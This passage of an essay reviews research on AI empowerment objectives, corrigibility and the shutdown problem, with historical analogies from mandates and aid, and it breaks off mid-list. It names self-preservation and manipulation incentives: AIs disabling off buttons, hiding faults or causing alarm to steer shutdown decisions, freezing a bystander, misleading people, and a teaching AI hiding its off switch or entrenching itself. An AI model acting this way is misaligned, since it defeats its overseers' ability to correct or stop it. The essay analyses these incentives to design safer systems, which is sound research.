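A scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager gives her more choice and her colleagues less. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* studies this problem on a five-by-five grid. An assistant moves boxes to help a user, while a bystander tries to reach goals of her own. The researchers trained assistants either to maximise the user's empowerment or to infer her goal and help her reach it. They then checked whether the bystander had less empowerment than she would have had with an assistant that acted at random. These are the shares of 100 random layouts in which she did:

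| What the assistant can do | Maximises user's empowerment | Infers user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

In one layout, the assistant stopped on the bystander's goal and stayed there. In another, it left her trapped in a corner because the user never needed to go there. When the assistant that inferred goals could freeze the bystander for three steps at a time, it did so whenever she moved near the user. The researchers suspect it treated her movements as interference. The empowerment assistant already assumed she would move at random, so it had less to gain from freezing her.

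The comparison with a random assistant makes some of these cases look worse than they are. A random assistant will sometimes free a trapped bystander by accident, so an assistant that leaves her in the corner counts as disempowering her, even though she would have been just as trapped with no assistant.

The paper also proves that the bystander must lose power overall if the assistant's harmful choices take away more power than she can gain from everything else it does. This is close to simple arithmetic. If ten such choices each reduce her power by at least 0.5 bits and she gains at most 3 bits elsewhere, she ends up at least 2 bits worse off. The result is useful because it shows that the outcome depends on how often the assistant makes these choices, so two assistants can affect her power very differently in the same layout.

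In a preliminary test, the researchers trained an assistant to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They looked at 106 layouts in which an assistant that served only the user had disempowered the bystander. The new assistant raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of them and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user reached significantly fewer goals. A sum also doesn't measure how evenly power is shared, since two people with 2 bits each have the same total as one with 4 bits and one with none.

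### Heitzig and Potham's objective

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose an objective that takes account of both people's limited skill and the way power is shared. They set it out more fully in August 2026, in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*. The AI goes through these steps:

1. It lists many goals that a person might have, without trying to find out which she really has.
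2. For each goal $g$, it estimates $C_g$, the probability that she would attain the goal if she pursued it. Delay reduces this figure. The estimate allows for her mistakes and for what other people and the AI itself will do.
3. It combines these estimates into her individual power, $I$.
4. It combines the power of everyone at one moment into $P$.
5. It combines $P$ over time, and over the different ways the future might go, into long-term human power, $L$.
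6. It tends to choose actions that lead to a higher $L$.

The formulas for steps 3 to 5 are:

$$I = \log_2 \sum_g C_g^{\,\zeta}$$

$$P = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h}$$

$$L = -\log_2 \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\sum_{t} \gamma^{t}\, 2^{-\eta P_t}\right)^{\rho}\right]$$

Here $h$ runs over people and $t$ over future moments, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the futures the AI considers possible. The designer chooses the other symbols:

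- ζ is above 1, and a higher value gives more credit for goals she can attain reliably.
- ξ is above 0, and a higher value gives more protection to the people with the least power.
- γ is below 1, and a lower value makes later power count for less.
- η is above 0, and a higher value favours power that stays steady over time.
- ρ is above 0, and a higher value makes the AI avoid uncertainty about how much power people will have.

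Unlike empowerment, the value given by the first formula can fall when a person loses skill. Suppose the programmer might want to fix any of four bugs and is certain to fix whichever she picks. If ζ is 2, her power is log₂(4 × 1²) = 2 bits, ignoring delay. If her chance of success with each bug falls to 0.5, her power is log₂(4 × 0.5²) = 0 bits. But the estimate includes the AI's help, so her power stays at 2 bits as long as the AI can fix every bug for her, even if her own skill declines.

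The second formula protects people who have little power. If two people have 1 bit each and ξ is 1, then $P$ is −log₂(0.5 + 0.5) = 0. If the AI takes one person's last bit and raises the other to 10 bits, $P$ falls slightly below 0, and no gain for the second person can make up for the loss. With three people, however, gains for two can outweigh the third's loss. If each starts with 1 bit, the AI can raise $P$ from −0.58 to −0.32 by leaving one with nothing and giving the others 3 bits each. To protect one person's last bit against any gains by a million others, the designer would have to set ξ to about 20.

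The AI maximises $L$ only "softly", meaning that it usually picks the action with the highest expected score but sometimes picks another. With a strictness setting of 5, it is 32 times as likely to choose an action worth 3 bits as one worth 2. Heitzig and Potham do this because their measure almost certainly misses something important about power, and an AI that fully maximised it might do great damage to whatever the measure leaves out.

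Heitzig and Potham prove that these formulas follow from a list of requirements and a few simplifying choices they made. For example, they require that adding a goal nobody could attain doesn't change a person's power, and that her powers in two unrelated activities add up. The proofs show what each requirement commits a designer to, but not that the requirements are right. The measure of power also depends heavily on the choice of goals. If the AI's list treats eight wall colours as eight goals and "getting medical care" as one, a paint shop could add more to a person's power than a hospital. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge this kind of distortion and suggest deriving the goals from the AI's model of the world, but that model also has to divide the world up somehow.

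### What the AI would do

Heitzig and Potham work out the AI's behaviour in several very simple situations. It would offer a limited number of options, because people choose badly from long lists. If ζ is 2 and a person's rationality is also 2 on the paper's scale, it would offer about six options. An AI that maximised ordinary empowerment would offer as many as it could.

The AI would also ask for confirmation before doing something irreversible. Suppose a person gives the wrong answer 10% of the time and discounts each step of delay by 1%. Asking her to confirm once raises her discounted chance of getting what she wants from 0.89 to 0.96, but asking a second time lowers it slightly, so the AI would ask once and then obey. It would also make binding promises about how it will respond to commands, because people can plan better when they know what it will do. Such promises could turn it into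 an assistant that follows instructions, like the robot that carries people wherever they point.

Heitzig and Potham tested the objective in a small grid world where a locked door stood between a person and her goal. The robot didn't know the goal, but in all five training runs it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. An unlocked door stays useful after the robot has gone, so in this case maximising her power also made her more independent. If the door had locked itself again after each use, the same objective would have given the robot a reason to stay and keep opening it.

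Some of the predicted behaviour is less desirable. If false beliefs helped people cooperate, the AI might mislead them about what others will do. It might also gain more power than the people it helps, for example by making discoveries that only it can understand.

Dependence could also make the AI harder to pause. In Heitzig and Potham's model, the AI usually disables a button that would destroy it but leaves a pause button working. Whether it leaves the pause button working depends on how much power the person loses while the AI is off, which is the assistance gap measured in bits. If she loses 10 bits, the AI leaves the button working only if it estimates that she will press it less than about one time in eleven. If she loses 20 bits, the limit is about one in twenty.

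### Planning for the AI's absence

Heitzig and Potham expect their AI to teach people useful skills, though they call this an intuition. They don't claim that the AI would make people less dependent on it. They say the designer could achieve that only by making the AI assume that it may fail.

In the locked-rooms example, the AI can either open every door, which gives the person 3 bits while it works and 1 bit after it fails, or leave the doors to her, so that she keeps using her four keys and has 2 bits either way. Let $q$ be the share of the future in which the AI expects to be out of action. If it simply averages the bits, opening every door gives 3 − 2$q$, so it leaves the doors to her only if $q$ is more than a half.

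Heitzig and Potham's formula is more cautious because it gives extra weight to times when people have little power. With ξ, η and ρ all set to 1, the AI prefers the plan with the lower average of $2^{-I}$:

$$\frac{1-q}{8} + \frac{q}{2} \quad \text{compared with} \quad \frac{1}{4}$$

It now leaves the doors to her if $q$ is more than a third. If η is 3, the threshold is a ninth.

A small risk of failure in each step can add up to a large $q$. Heitzig and Potham suggest a failure rate higher than the AI's discount rate. If the AI discounts the future by 1% per step and assumes a 1% chance per step of failing permanently, about half the weight in its calculation falls on the time after it has failed. In this example, that is more than enough to make it leave the doors to her.

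Treating the AI as certain to be absent would be too extreme. The AI would get no credit for opening doors for someone who can't turn a handle, however much she needed the help. Assuming only some chance of failure gives the AI credit for that help and a reason to prepare her for a time without it. But the assumed chance may be far higher than the real one, in which case it is a setting for how much independence should count. If it is set high, people could lose a lot of help from an AI that hardly ever breaks down.

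Heitzig and Potham also describe a version of the AI that assumes it may become corrupted and start working to reduce human power. That AI would have a reason to avoid taking sole control of the systems people rely on, and to make sure that people could resist it. This goes further than preparing for a breakdown, because people's skills are of little use if the AI has locked them out of those systems.

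The assumption of failure seems to fix the example with the keys, but two problems remain. The AI could prepare for its own failure by building a second robot, which the person would then depend on instead. The AI's model of people also has to include how they lose skills. If it assumes that the programmer debugs as well after ten years without practice as she did before, the AI will find no benefit in her practising, however likely it thinks its own failure is. The model would need something like Huang and Vishnoi's equations for learning and forgetting. The 2026 paper doesn't test either version of the change.

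### Power over the AI itself

Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, propose a narrower kind of empowerment. They want to train language models whose single overriding goal is to empower a designated person or group, called the principal, to understand, correct and control the AI. Potham worked on both proposals, which are meant to expand what people can do instead of teaching the AI what is good for them. Both also lead the AI to ask before it does something irreversible.

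The main difference is what people gain power over. Heitzig and Potham's AI increases everyone's power to attain goals in the world, and it may resist being switched off if that would leave people worse off. A corrigible AI increases the principal's power over the AI, so it shuts down when told to. It also does much less on its own initiative. In one of Potham and Harms's examples, the AI may suggest a trip to the shop when the principal seems to need groceries, but it shouldn't buy food unasked. In another, the principal orders the AI to kill a burglar. The AI warns that this can't be undone and suggests disabling him instead, but obeys when the principal insists. An objective that also counted the burglar's power would weigh heavily against killing him.

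A corrigible AI would have some reason to limit people's dependence on it, because they need certain skills, such as reading code, to correct it. But it would have much less reason to preserve skills that aren't needed for correction, such as cooking or finding their way home.

Potham and Harms also give an example that suggests how far the AI should go to protect those skills. The principal gets drunk every Friday, which makes them temporarily worse at correcting the AI. The AI considers secretly giving them a drug that would stop the craving, and expects they would later be glad. It rejects the idea because this could shift power from the principal to itself. Instead, it suggests that they stop drinking, openly offers the drug, and accepts their refusal. By the same reasoning, it could tell the programmer that her debugging is getting worse and offer her practice, but it shouldn't withhold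 fixes to make her learn.

Potham and Harms suggest that corrigibility may reinforce itself, since a nearly corrigible AI would help people find and fix its remaining flaws. There is very little evidence either way, and Harms said in an interview recorded in October 2025 that essentially no empirical work had followed the proposal. He has also withdrawn a formula he had suggested for measuring the principal's power. It took the difference between how well things go in two situations, and the one it subtracted turned out to be the ordinary one, in which people act on their own values. An AI could therefore have raised its score by making ordinary life terrible, much as an AI rewarded for shrinking the assistance gap could do so by giving worse help.

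## How this aim differs from shutdown

Switching an AI off stops the machine, but it doesn't change what people can do without it. The AI can be on or off, and the people who use it can be dependent or not, so there are four combinations. In an ambulance service they might look like this:

| | Dispatchers can manage without the AI | Dispatchers depend on the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI on | They use it because it is faster | They can't send crews reliably without it |
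| AI off | They send crews themselves | Some calls go unanswered |

An AI can reduce the dispatchers' dependence on it while it stays on, by changing what they can do without it. Shutting it down only stops it from running, so dispatchers who depend on it can't do their work until they relearn how or someone restores the AI.

### The shutdown problem

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, expect more of a corrigible AI than turning off on command. It has to meet at least four requirements:

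- It tolerates, and preferably helps with, its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off.
- It doesn't manipulate or deceive them.
- It tends to repair safety measures such as a shutdown button if they break, or at least reports the fault.
- It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it, even as it changes itself or builds new systems.

An AI can accept shutdown without teaching people to manage without it. A corrigible AI, one that lets people correct it or turn it off, could do dispatchers' work for twenty years and then shut down when asked, leaving them unable to do the work themselves. Another AI could teach the dispatchers to do their work well but disable its own off switch.

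An AI might resist being shut down because it can achieve almost any goal better by staying on. In Stuart Russell's words, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Similarly, an AI can't finish teaching a course if it is off.

Soares and colleagues study a small version of this difficulty, which they call the shutdown problem. The AI should do its normal work well until someone presses a button, then shut down. It should not stop people from pressing the button or cause them to press it, and any AI it builds should obey the button too. One obvious design gives the AI points for its work if nobody presses the button and points for shutting down if somebody does. Soares and colleagues prove that this design fails if shutting down earns too few points or too many.

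Suppose the AI will earn 10 points if it carries on working, and there is a 50% chance that people will press the button. It can hide a fault, which cuts that chance to 10%, or cause alarm, which raises it to 90%. Either trick takes effort and costs it 1 of the 10 points. Its expected scores are:

| Points for shutting down | Leaves people alone | Hides a fault | Causes alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 8.3 | 2.7 |
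| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 15 | 12.5 | 9.6 | 14.4 |

The AI hides the fault if shutting down earns 2 points, which is less than carrying on earns, and causes alarm if it earns 15, which is more. Soares and colleagues warn that in the second case the AI might deliberately do harm to get people to press the button. It doesn't try to influence their decision when shutting down is worth exactly as much as carrying on, so the designer has to keep the two equal as the AI's prospects change.

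They argue that adding penalties for deception doesn't solve the problem. The AI would still gain by influencing its programmers, so it would look for ways to influence them that the penalties don't cover. They compare the penalties to a cooling element added to a toaster that burns bread.

Thornley (2024), in *The Shutdown Problem*, proves three theorems about a wider range of AI systems. Roughly, they imply that:

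1. An AI that prefers the button to stay unpressed will try to stop people from pressing it, and an AI that prefers the opposite will try to get them to press it.
2. An AI that is discriminating enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences.
3. A patient AI will sometimes sacrifice part of its goal now to prevent or cause a shutdown later, and a more patient one will sacrifice more.

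To "prefer" something here only means to act as if one ranked it higher. Thornley's example is an AI that discovers facts. Suppose it could discover 0 to 5 facts before an early shutdown, or 0 to 5 in a longer run, which gives 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. If the AI always prefers more facts to fewer in runs of the same length, and its preferences are complete and consistent, it can be neutral about at most 6 of these pairs. In at least 30, it prefers either the shorter or the longer run. If it is also patient, it will give up facts now to influence when it shuts down. For example, if it would rather discover 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today, it will give up the 50 to prevent a shutdown tonight.

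Thornley's result about patience matters for teaching, though he doesn't discuss it. An AI that gives a programmer hints now so that she can debug alone in six months accepts slower work for a better result later. The same patience gives the AI a reason to make sure it is still running then.

The theorems assume that the AI has no aversion to manipulating the shutdown button as such. Developers could train it to avoid doing so, but Thornley doubts that they could tell whether it had learned this broadly enough. An AI that had learned not to block the button might still build a decoy or talk people out of pressing the real one.

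Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that this reasoning leaves out what happens when people ask the AI to stop. He gives the example of his dog, which likes to eat what it finds on walks but drops it when told to. An AI might likewise prefer to keep running only until someone asks it to shut down. The request is a sign that something is going wrong, and an AI that gives weight to people's wishes has a further reason to comply. Thorstad concludes that the theorems don't show that an AI about to cause a catastrophe would be hard to shut down, unless one also assumes that the AI is badly confused about what people want or largely indifferent to their wishes.

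He is right that the theorems need this extra assumption, but his argument is less reassuring about an AI that teaches. People who depend on an AI may misjudge whether they are ready to do without it. An AI that cares about them could still treat their request as a mistake, as a teacher might if a struggling pupil asked to drop the course.

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) found that seven recent models obeyed the great majority of shutdown requests when they could check who had sent them, though none obeyed every time.

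### An AI whose only goal is to shut down

Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose giving an AI shutdown as its only final goal. Developers would then put something in its way until it had done useful work. For example, they could lock its shutdown button in a safe and offer to open the safe in exchange for completed tasks. Goldstein and Robinson claim three benefits:

- Shutdown is easier to define and reward than a goal such as human flourishing. A developer could define it as the AI's use of computing power falling below a set level.
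- The AI is unlikely to keep protecting its success. An AI that has to make at least 1,000 paperclips can never be quite certain that it has done so, so it may go on counting them and making more. They call this entrenchment. An AI that has shut down can't do it.
- The goal acts as a tripwire. If the AI learns to hack, it can break into the safe and shut itself down, so it has no need to use the skill against people.

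The main worry about an AI that aims to be shut down, which Soares and colleagues raised, is that it would manipulate people into switching it off. For example, an AI whose job is to draw cute animals might start drawing disturbing ones so that someone switches it off. Goldstein and Robinson reply that this is a safe way to fail, because the AI is off and its developers can fix the design. The developers could, for example, punish misbehaviour with a slow shutdown, which would leave the AI with too little computing power to cause trouble but keep it from being fully off. Doing the work would then be a better route to its goal. Goldstein and Robinson think critics would have to show that no such design could work.

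This reply works well for an AI that draws animals, but less well for one that runs a power grid, where the first attempt to frighten people could do serious damage. Goldstein and Robinson accept that the approach might fail for superintelligent AI. They also suggest using shutdown-seeking AI only to test the development process, then deploying systems with other goals. That would prevent the deployed systems from manipulating people into switching them off, but it would also remove the tripwire.

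A shutdown-seeking AI need not be corrigible. It may resist attempts to change its goal, because a new goal would make it less likely to shut down.

An AI whose goal is to shut down differs from one that aims to make itself unnecessary, because it has no reason to make sure people can manage after it has gone. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) describes people who become extremely dependent on an AI that can't shut itself down, until it works out how. They might not be able to fall back on an earlier version, because earlier versions might also be able to shut down if the cause was a change in the world, such as a widely publicised discovery. The shutdown would stop a dangerous AI, but it would also be a disaster for the people who relied on it.

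### A switch that people can afford to use

A working off switch doesn't help much if people depend on the AI too heavily to use it. Suppose a faulty AI will do 40 units of harm if it keeps running. People who would lose 100 units by stopping it will rightly leave it on, because stopping it would harm them more. People who would lose only 5 units will stop it, so being able to manage without the AI reduces their loss from 40 units to 5.

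People are rarely certain that an AI is faulty, which makes independence matter even more. If they stop the AI only when the expected harm is greater than the loss from stopping it, they need this much confidence:

| Loss from stopping the AI | How likely the fault has to be |
|---|---|
| 5 | More than 12.5% |
| 30 | More than 75% |
| 100 | They leave it on even if they are certain |

People who can manage without the AI can stop using it when they only suspect it is doing harm, while people who depend on it have to wait for stronger evidence, and the AI may do more harm in the meantime.

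*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) predicts that shutting AI off will become increasingly harmful as livelihoods come to depend on it and people lose the skills to take back control. The paper compares AI to power grids, which nobody can shut off without causing immense harm.

Training people to work without an AI reduces only some of the obstacles to shutting it down. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) lists several reasons people might refuse to take an AI offline even when they recognise that they should. A hospital may be unable to run without it, a company may need the revenue, or managers who have staked their reputations on the project may be reluctant to admit that it has gone wrong. Training can help the hospital's staff take over, but the managers would still face the embarrassment of admitting failure.

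### Why an AI that teaches might resist shutdown

An AI that makes people independent gives them more freedom to switch it off, but it may also have a reason to stop them from doing so. Suppose, again as an illustration, that each month of teaching has a 0.2 chance of completing the handover. The chance that it is complete after $n$ months is:

$$1 - 0.8^{n}$$

The probability that the handover is complete is 0.89 after ten months and 0.49 after three. If the AI's objective assigns 100 points to a completed handover, a shutdown after three months instead of the expected ten would lower its expected score by about 40 points.

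The AI's incentive to avoid shutdown is stronger if three months pass and the handover is still incomplete. Shutting down would then reduce its chance of finishing in the remaining seven months from 0.79 to zero. This loss is greatest while people still depend on the AI, which is also when they are least able to overrule it. It could hide the off switch or persuade them that they aren't ready to manage without it.

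The AI may also have a reason to stay after the handover, if its goal is for people to remain independent. Suppose that people who have taken over a task have a 5% chance each year of slipping back into dependence, perhaps because a company sells them a new assistant. By staying as a guard, the AI could cut this to 1%. People would then have an 82% chance of remaining independent for 20 years if the AI stays, and a 36% chance if it leaves.

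An AI could entrench itself in order to keep people independent. For example, it could keep testing people to make sure they hadn't lost their skills, or block the sale of other assistants. This would defeat its purpose, because people would then depend on the AI to stay independent.

### Possible repairs

Developers could try to remove these incentives by changing what the AI gets rewarded for.

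With a one-time reward, the AI would get 100 points when people first passed a test without it, and nothing after that. Once it was certain it had earned the reward, it would gain nothing by staying on as a guard. If the reward depended on whether people were truly independent, the AI might keep testing them to be sure. Rewarding the test result alone would remove that uncertainty, but it would also bring back all the ways of cheating on a measure of dependence.

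A one-time reward doesn't make an early shutdown any more acceptable to the AI. Developers could compensate it for shutting down early, as Soares and colleagues' example suggests, but the amount would have to keep changing. It would need to fall from 79 points with seven months left to 20 with one month left, when the AI can expect to earn only 20 more. If the compensation stayed at 79, the AI would gain 59 points by provoking people into switching it off in the last month. Even with the right compensation, it would have no reason to repair a broken switch, because it would do equally well whether or not the switch worked.

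A deadline is simpler, though someone has to choose the date. If the AI earns points only for a handover completed within ten months, it gains nothing by guarding people afterwards. Goldstein and Robinson think that goals with a fixed date may be especially resistant to entrenchment, unless the AI is unsure what the date is. But the AI still has a reason to stay on until the deadline. Moving the deadline to three months would remove its reason to resist a shutdown at that point, but also lower the chance of a handover to 0.49.

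Developers could instead make the AI impatient, an approach Thornley considers promising but with a drawback. If a handover counts for half as much with each month of delay, an AI with seven months left would lose about 17 points from a shutdown instead of 79. But the AI would be a bad teacher, because a lesson worth 32 points to it in five months would be worth only 1 point today. It would skip the lesson if a quick fix earned it 2 points now.

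Thorstad describes another approach, in which Cullen and colleagues train AI agents to have no preference between runs of different lengths. An AI teacher trained this way would teach as well as it could in three months or in ten, without trying to influence how long it got. Thorstad thinks this training could greatly reduce performance. In simple games where an agent can gain time by pressing a button, an ordinary agent presses it and collects more coins, while an agent trained this way chooses at random between the long game and the short one. This seems less of a problem for a teacher, because people can decide how long the lessons last. They would have to remember that the AI won't ask for more time when it needs it.

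Shutdown could also be used as the reward for teaching, a possibility Goldstein and Robinson don't discuss. The AI would get access to its shutdown button only after people passed a test without its help. It would have a reason to teach quickly, and no reason to resist an early shutdown or stay on as a guard. But it might frighten people into switching it off before they were ready, or bypass the test and shut itself down.

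All of these repairs adjust the AI's incentives and hope that obedience follows. Nayebi puts obedience first. His AI has five separate values, in strict order:

1. It waits for human approval before it acts.
2. It keeps the off switch within people's reach.
3. It tells the truth.
4. It avoids large or irreversible effects.
5. It does its task well.

The handover would be the AI's task, so it would rank last among the five values. The AI adds up its scores on all five, but gives the higher-ranked values enough weight that the task can never outweigh them. For example, suppose each value has a score between −1 and 1, and the weights are 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1. Acting without approval instead of waiting for it lowers the total by 20 points, while the best possible handover adds only 2 points more than the worst. This works only if the handover's value is limited.

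Because the AI lets people switch it off, they may stop the teaching too soon. If they do so after three months, the chance of a handover is 0.49 instead of 0.89. This risk seems worth accepting, because the AI may be wrong about whether people need more lessons, or about what independence means. If people were wrong to switch it off, they can usually switch it back on.

Nayebi proves that an AI built this way is unlikely to break the higher rules, provided it has learned all five values accurately enough and plans well enough. That is a demanding condition, and he says that measuring truthfulness and side effects for AI agents that work for hours will need better training data. The order of the values could also interfere with teaching. Putting engineers back in charge of a power station is a large change, so the fourth value might delay the handover, depending on how the designer measures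 side effects.

A developer could give independence a higher priority without letting it override the off switch. Nayebi's model includes a measure of how much control people have lost, which rises when the AI does something risky. The AI mustn't choose an action that it expects to raise this measure more than doing nothing would. A developer could count growing dependence as lost control, though Nayebi doesn't suggest this. The AI would then have to avoid making people more dependent, whatever its task.

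Nayebi proves that a corrigible AI can still leave people worse off, and that an AI can benefit people without being corrigible. To show that his design benefits people on balance, he has to assume that they switch the AI off whenever that would be better for them, and that an immediate shutdown wouldn't itself be harmful on average. The second assumption could easily fail for an ambulance service that can't send crews without its AI. Teaching the dispatchers to work without the AI would help make that assumption true.

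## Who decides when the AI should withdraw

An ambulance service that has trained its dispatchers to work without an AI still has to decide when to take the AI away. It could set a date, wait until the dispatchers pass a test, wait until they ask, or let the AI decide. Any of these rules can end help too early or too late, and each gives someone a chance to cheat.

| Rule | Who could abuse it | How help might end too early | How help might end too late |
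|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed date | Whoever sets the date or can extend it | The date arrives before the dispatchers can cope | They are ready years before the date |
| Test of competence | Whoever writes and marks the test | An easy test passes people who then fail on real calls | The examiner keeps raising the pass mark |
| Request by the people helped | Anyone who can pressure or mislead them | They overestimate their own skill | They have grown comfortable and never ask |
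| The helper's own judgement | The helper, or whoever controls it | The helper leaves to save money or effort | The helper keeps finding reasons to stay |

Help can go on too long even if nobody cheats, because a cautious manager will tend to delay withdrawing the AI. If the service takes it away too early, calls go wrong and everyone knows whose decision it was, whereas waiting too long has no effect that anyone would notice.

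A judge who gains from the AI staying will wait even longer. Suppose it would cost the service £2 million to end the help too early, and £500,000 to keep the AI for another year after the dispatchers are ready. The service should end the help once it is more than 80% sure that they are ready. Now suppose the AI's supplier decides instead. Even if the supplier cares about the service's losses as much as its own, a profit of £300,000 from another year would make it wait until it was more than 92% sure. If the profit were over £500,000, the supplier would never end the help, even if it were certain that the dispatchers were ready.

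### Parents, colonial rulers and aid donors

Families use several of these rules at once. In England, a child legally becomes an adult at 18, whether or not she can cook or manage money. The date is crude, but parents who enjoy being in charge can't postpone it. The law also uses a test of competence for some decisions. In *Gillick v West Norfolk and Wisbech Area Health Authority* (1985), the House of Lords held that a child under 16 can consent to medical treatment if she understands it well enough. Her doctor usually assesses this, so a parent who wants to keep control doesn't decide whether she is competent. Most parents go on helping after the child turns 18, which reduces the harm if that date comes too early.

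Colonial rulers had more to gain from staying. After the First World War, the League of Nations' mandate system placed former German colonies and Ottoman territories under the control of Britain, France and other powers. Article 22 of the League's Covenant described the inhabitants as peoples "not yet able to stand by themselves" who needed the "tutelage" of "advanced nations". Many of them had governed themselves before any colonial power arrived. The article set no date for independence. A commission in Geneva reviewed each territory every year, but it relied heavily on reports from the power that ran it.

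South Africa used its mandate over South West Africa to stay for as long as it could. It tried to annex the territory after the Second World War and remained after the United Nations General Assembly ended the mandate in 1966. The territory became independent as Namibia only in 1990.

Britain left Iraq much sooner, partly because it had found a way to keep what it wanted there. *The Guardians* (Pedersen, 2015), a history of the mandates, describes how Britain secured its interests, including its air bases, by treaty before Iraq became independent. In 1931, the League's commission listed conditions for ending a mandate, including a working government, adequate finances, fair courts and the ability to keep the peace. Britain assured the League that Iraq was ready, and Iraq became independent in October 1932. In August 1933, Iraqi troops massacred Assyrian Christians in and around the town of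 Simele. Britain's reason for declaring Iraq ready, like South Africa's for never declaring its own mandate ready, had little to do with the inhabitants.

The United Nations replaced the mandates with trusteeships and improved the supervision. Half the seats on its Trusteeship Council went to countries that ran no trust territories. The Council could also send missions and hear petitions from the inhabitants.

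In one case, the United Nations set a deadline, giving Italy ten years to prepare Somalia for independence. Somalia became independent in July 1960, a few months early, and the army seized power in 1969. We can't know whether a later date would have prevented the coup, but Italy had earlier ruled much of the country for decades without preparing Somalis to govern it. The deadline at least kept Italy from extending its own stay.

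In another case, the United Nations asked the inhabitants of British Togoland in 1956 whether to join the Gold Coast, which was about to become independent as Ghana, or remain under trusteeship for the time being. About 58% of voters chose to join, although a majority in the south voted against it. Before people can ask a helper to leave, someone has to decide who counts as "the people" and what happens to those who disagree.

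By 1960, the General Assembly no longer accepted tests of readiness, and its declaration on colonial independence stated that inadequate preparation "should never serve as a pretext for delaying independence". This rule is sensible when the ruler also judges readiness, but less so for an ambulance service, where callers may die if the dispatchers aren't ready.

Aid donors often want to leave, but they can struggle to make programmes last without their money. In *The Illusion of Sustainability* (2007), Michael Kremer and Edward Miguel studied a charity in Kenya that gave schoolchildren free drugs against intestinal worms. The charity tried several ways to make the programme less dependent on outside money. Charging families part of the cost reduced the number of children treated by 80%. Lessons on how to avoid worms didn't change the children's behaviour, and asking people to commit to treatment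 in advance also failed.

Each family had too little reason to pay for treatment, because much of the benefit of treating one child goes to other children, who are then less likely to catch worms. The power engineers who wouldn't train unless everyone did had the same problem. Anyone can swallow a pill, so a test of competence would have shown that these families were ready to do without the charity, and most of their children would then have gone untreated. Before withdrawing, a donor or an AI also has to check who will pay for the work and whether they will want to.

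For most AI systems, the safest arrangement seems to combine these rules. The people being helped should be able to end the help at any time, and an outside body should test them so they know what they are risking. A fixed date is a good backstop if the AI has to leave then unless people ask it to stay. The AI can give its opinion, but it shouldn't grade the test or move the date, since it may have an incentive to stay.

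### Three proposals for powerful AI

These rules are harder to apply to an AI that helps run the whole world. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposes that a superintelligence should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and decides on box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls the choice Fred would make if he knew, box B, his "volition". The AI would work out what people's volitions had in common and act on that.

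Yudkowsky expects this design to contain a "switchover to a direct voting system when people are grown enough to handle it". If people vote to run their hospitals without AI, but the AI predicts that they will be horrified by the deaths that follow, it may act on its prediction instead of the vote. As people become wiser, their votes will match its predictions more often, until a vote is enough to settle the matter. Yudkowsky likes that this doesn't require a separate rule, because the AI always follows people's volition and their votes eventually express it.

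This makes the AI the judge of whether people are ready. If they insist that they can manage and the AI predicts that they will regret it, their insistence looks like more evidence that they aren't ready. Colonial rulers could treat demands for independence in the same way. Unlike those rulers, a correctly built AI would have no interest of its own in staying, but people would find that very hard to check.

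Yudkowsky wouldn't trust a person with this power. He thinks that if a friend has heard your argument and still disagrees, that settles it, though he notes that society makes a "dangerous" exception for parents and children. He allows the AI to go further because it could predict people far better than they can predict one another. He also includes several safeguards:

- The AI should need much stronger agreement to do something specific than to prevent something.
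- If people's wishes are too chaotic to predict, it should leave the problem alone, call a programmer or shut down.
- If people's volitions are against having such a system, it should replace itself with something else or shut down.
- A "Last Judge" might look at the predicted outcome before the AI starts, and answer yes or no.

He is unsure about the Last Judge, because even a good future might horrify someone from the present, just as the America of 2000 would have horrified many Americans in 1800. The judge would also do their work before the AI began, so they couldn't later tell it that people had grown up.

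Direct voting wouldn't necessarily make people independent either. They could vote on everything while the AI carried out every decision, and be helpless if it stopped. Yudkowsky describes a handover of decisions, which may not include the work of carrying them out. He also warned that he might scrap the proposal within a year.

Goertzel (2011) prefers to set a date for the AI to withdraw. "A nanny watches over children while they grow up, and then goes away," he writes in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* He imagines an AI about as far above people in intelligence as people are above apes, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of a huge number of robots. It would help abolish disease and scarcity, and prevent dangerous new technologies while people worked out how to build something better.

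Goertzel's AI nanny must hand control to a more intelligent AI, not to people, within 200 years. People would benefit from having that time to study what kind of AI they want, but the plan doesn't require them to be able to run anything themselves by the end.

Goertzel admits that 200 years is a somewhat arbitrary number. If people solve the problem after 20 years, they have to wait another 180, which he thinks is tolerable because life under the nanny would be pleasant. If they haven't solved it after 200, he says they could launch the nanny again, perhaps with a better condition for ending its rule. The time limit therefore offers less protection than it seems to, because each failure to prepare becomes a reason for another term. Goertzel answers only "Oops" to the objection that people may be unable to undo the mistake if someone finds a fatal flaw soon after the launch.

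The designers could also abuse the plan by secretly making the nanny obey them. Goertzel thinks an open, international and democratic project would make this less likely. He gives the nanny a strong inhibition against doing anything most people would oppose if they knew about it in advance, but he doesn't let a majority dismiss the nanny.

The forum post on reciprocal power proposes a test of competence instead, and it tests communities, not individuals. Its author takes the test from Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who studied how people share pastures, fisheries and irrigation systems without ruining them. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom describes the Swiss village of Törbel, where a rule from 1517 stopped anyone from sending more cows to the shared summer pasture than they could feed through the winter. She found eight conditions that long-lasting arrangements of this kind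 tend to share:

1. It is clear who may use the resource and where it ends.
2. The rules suit local conditions.
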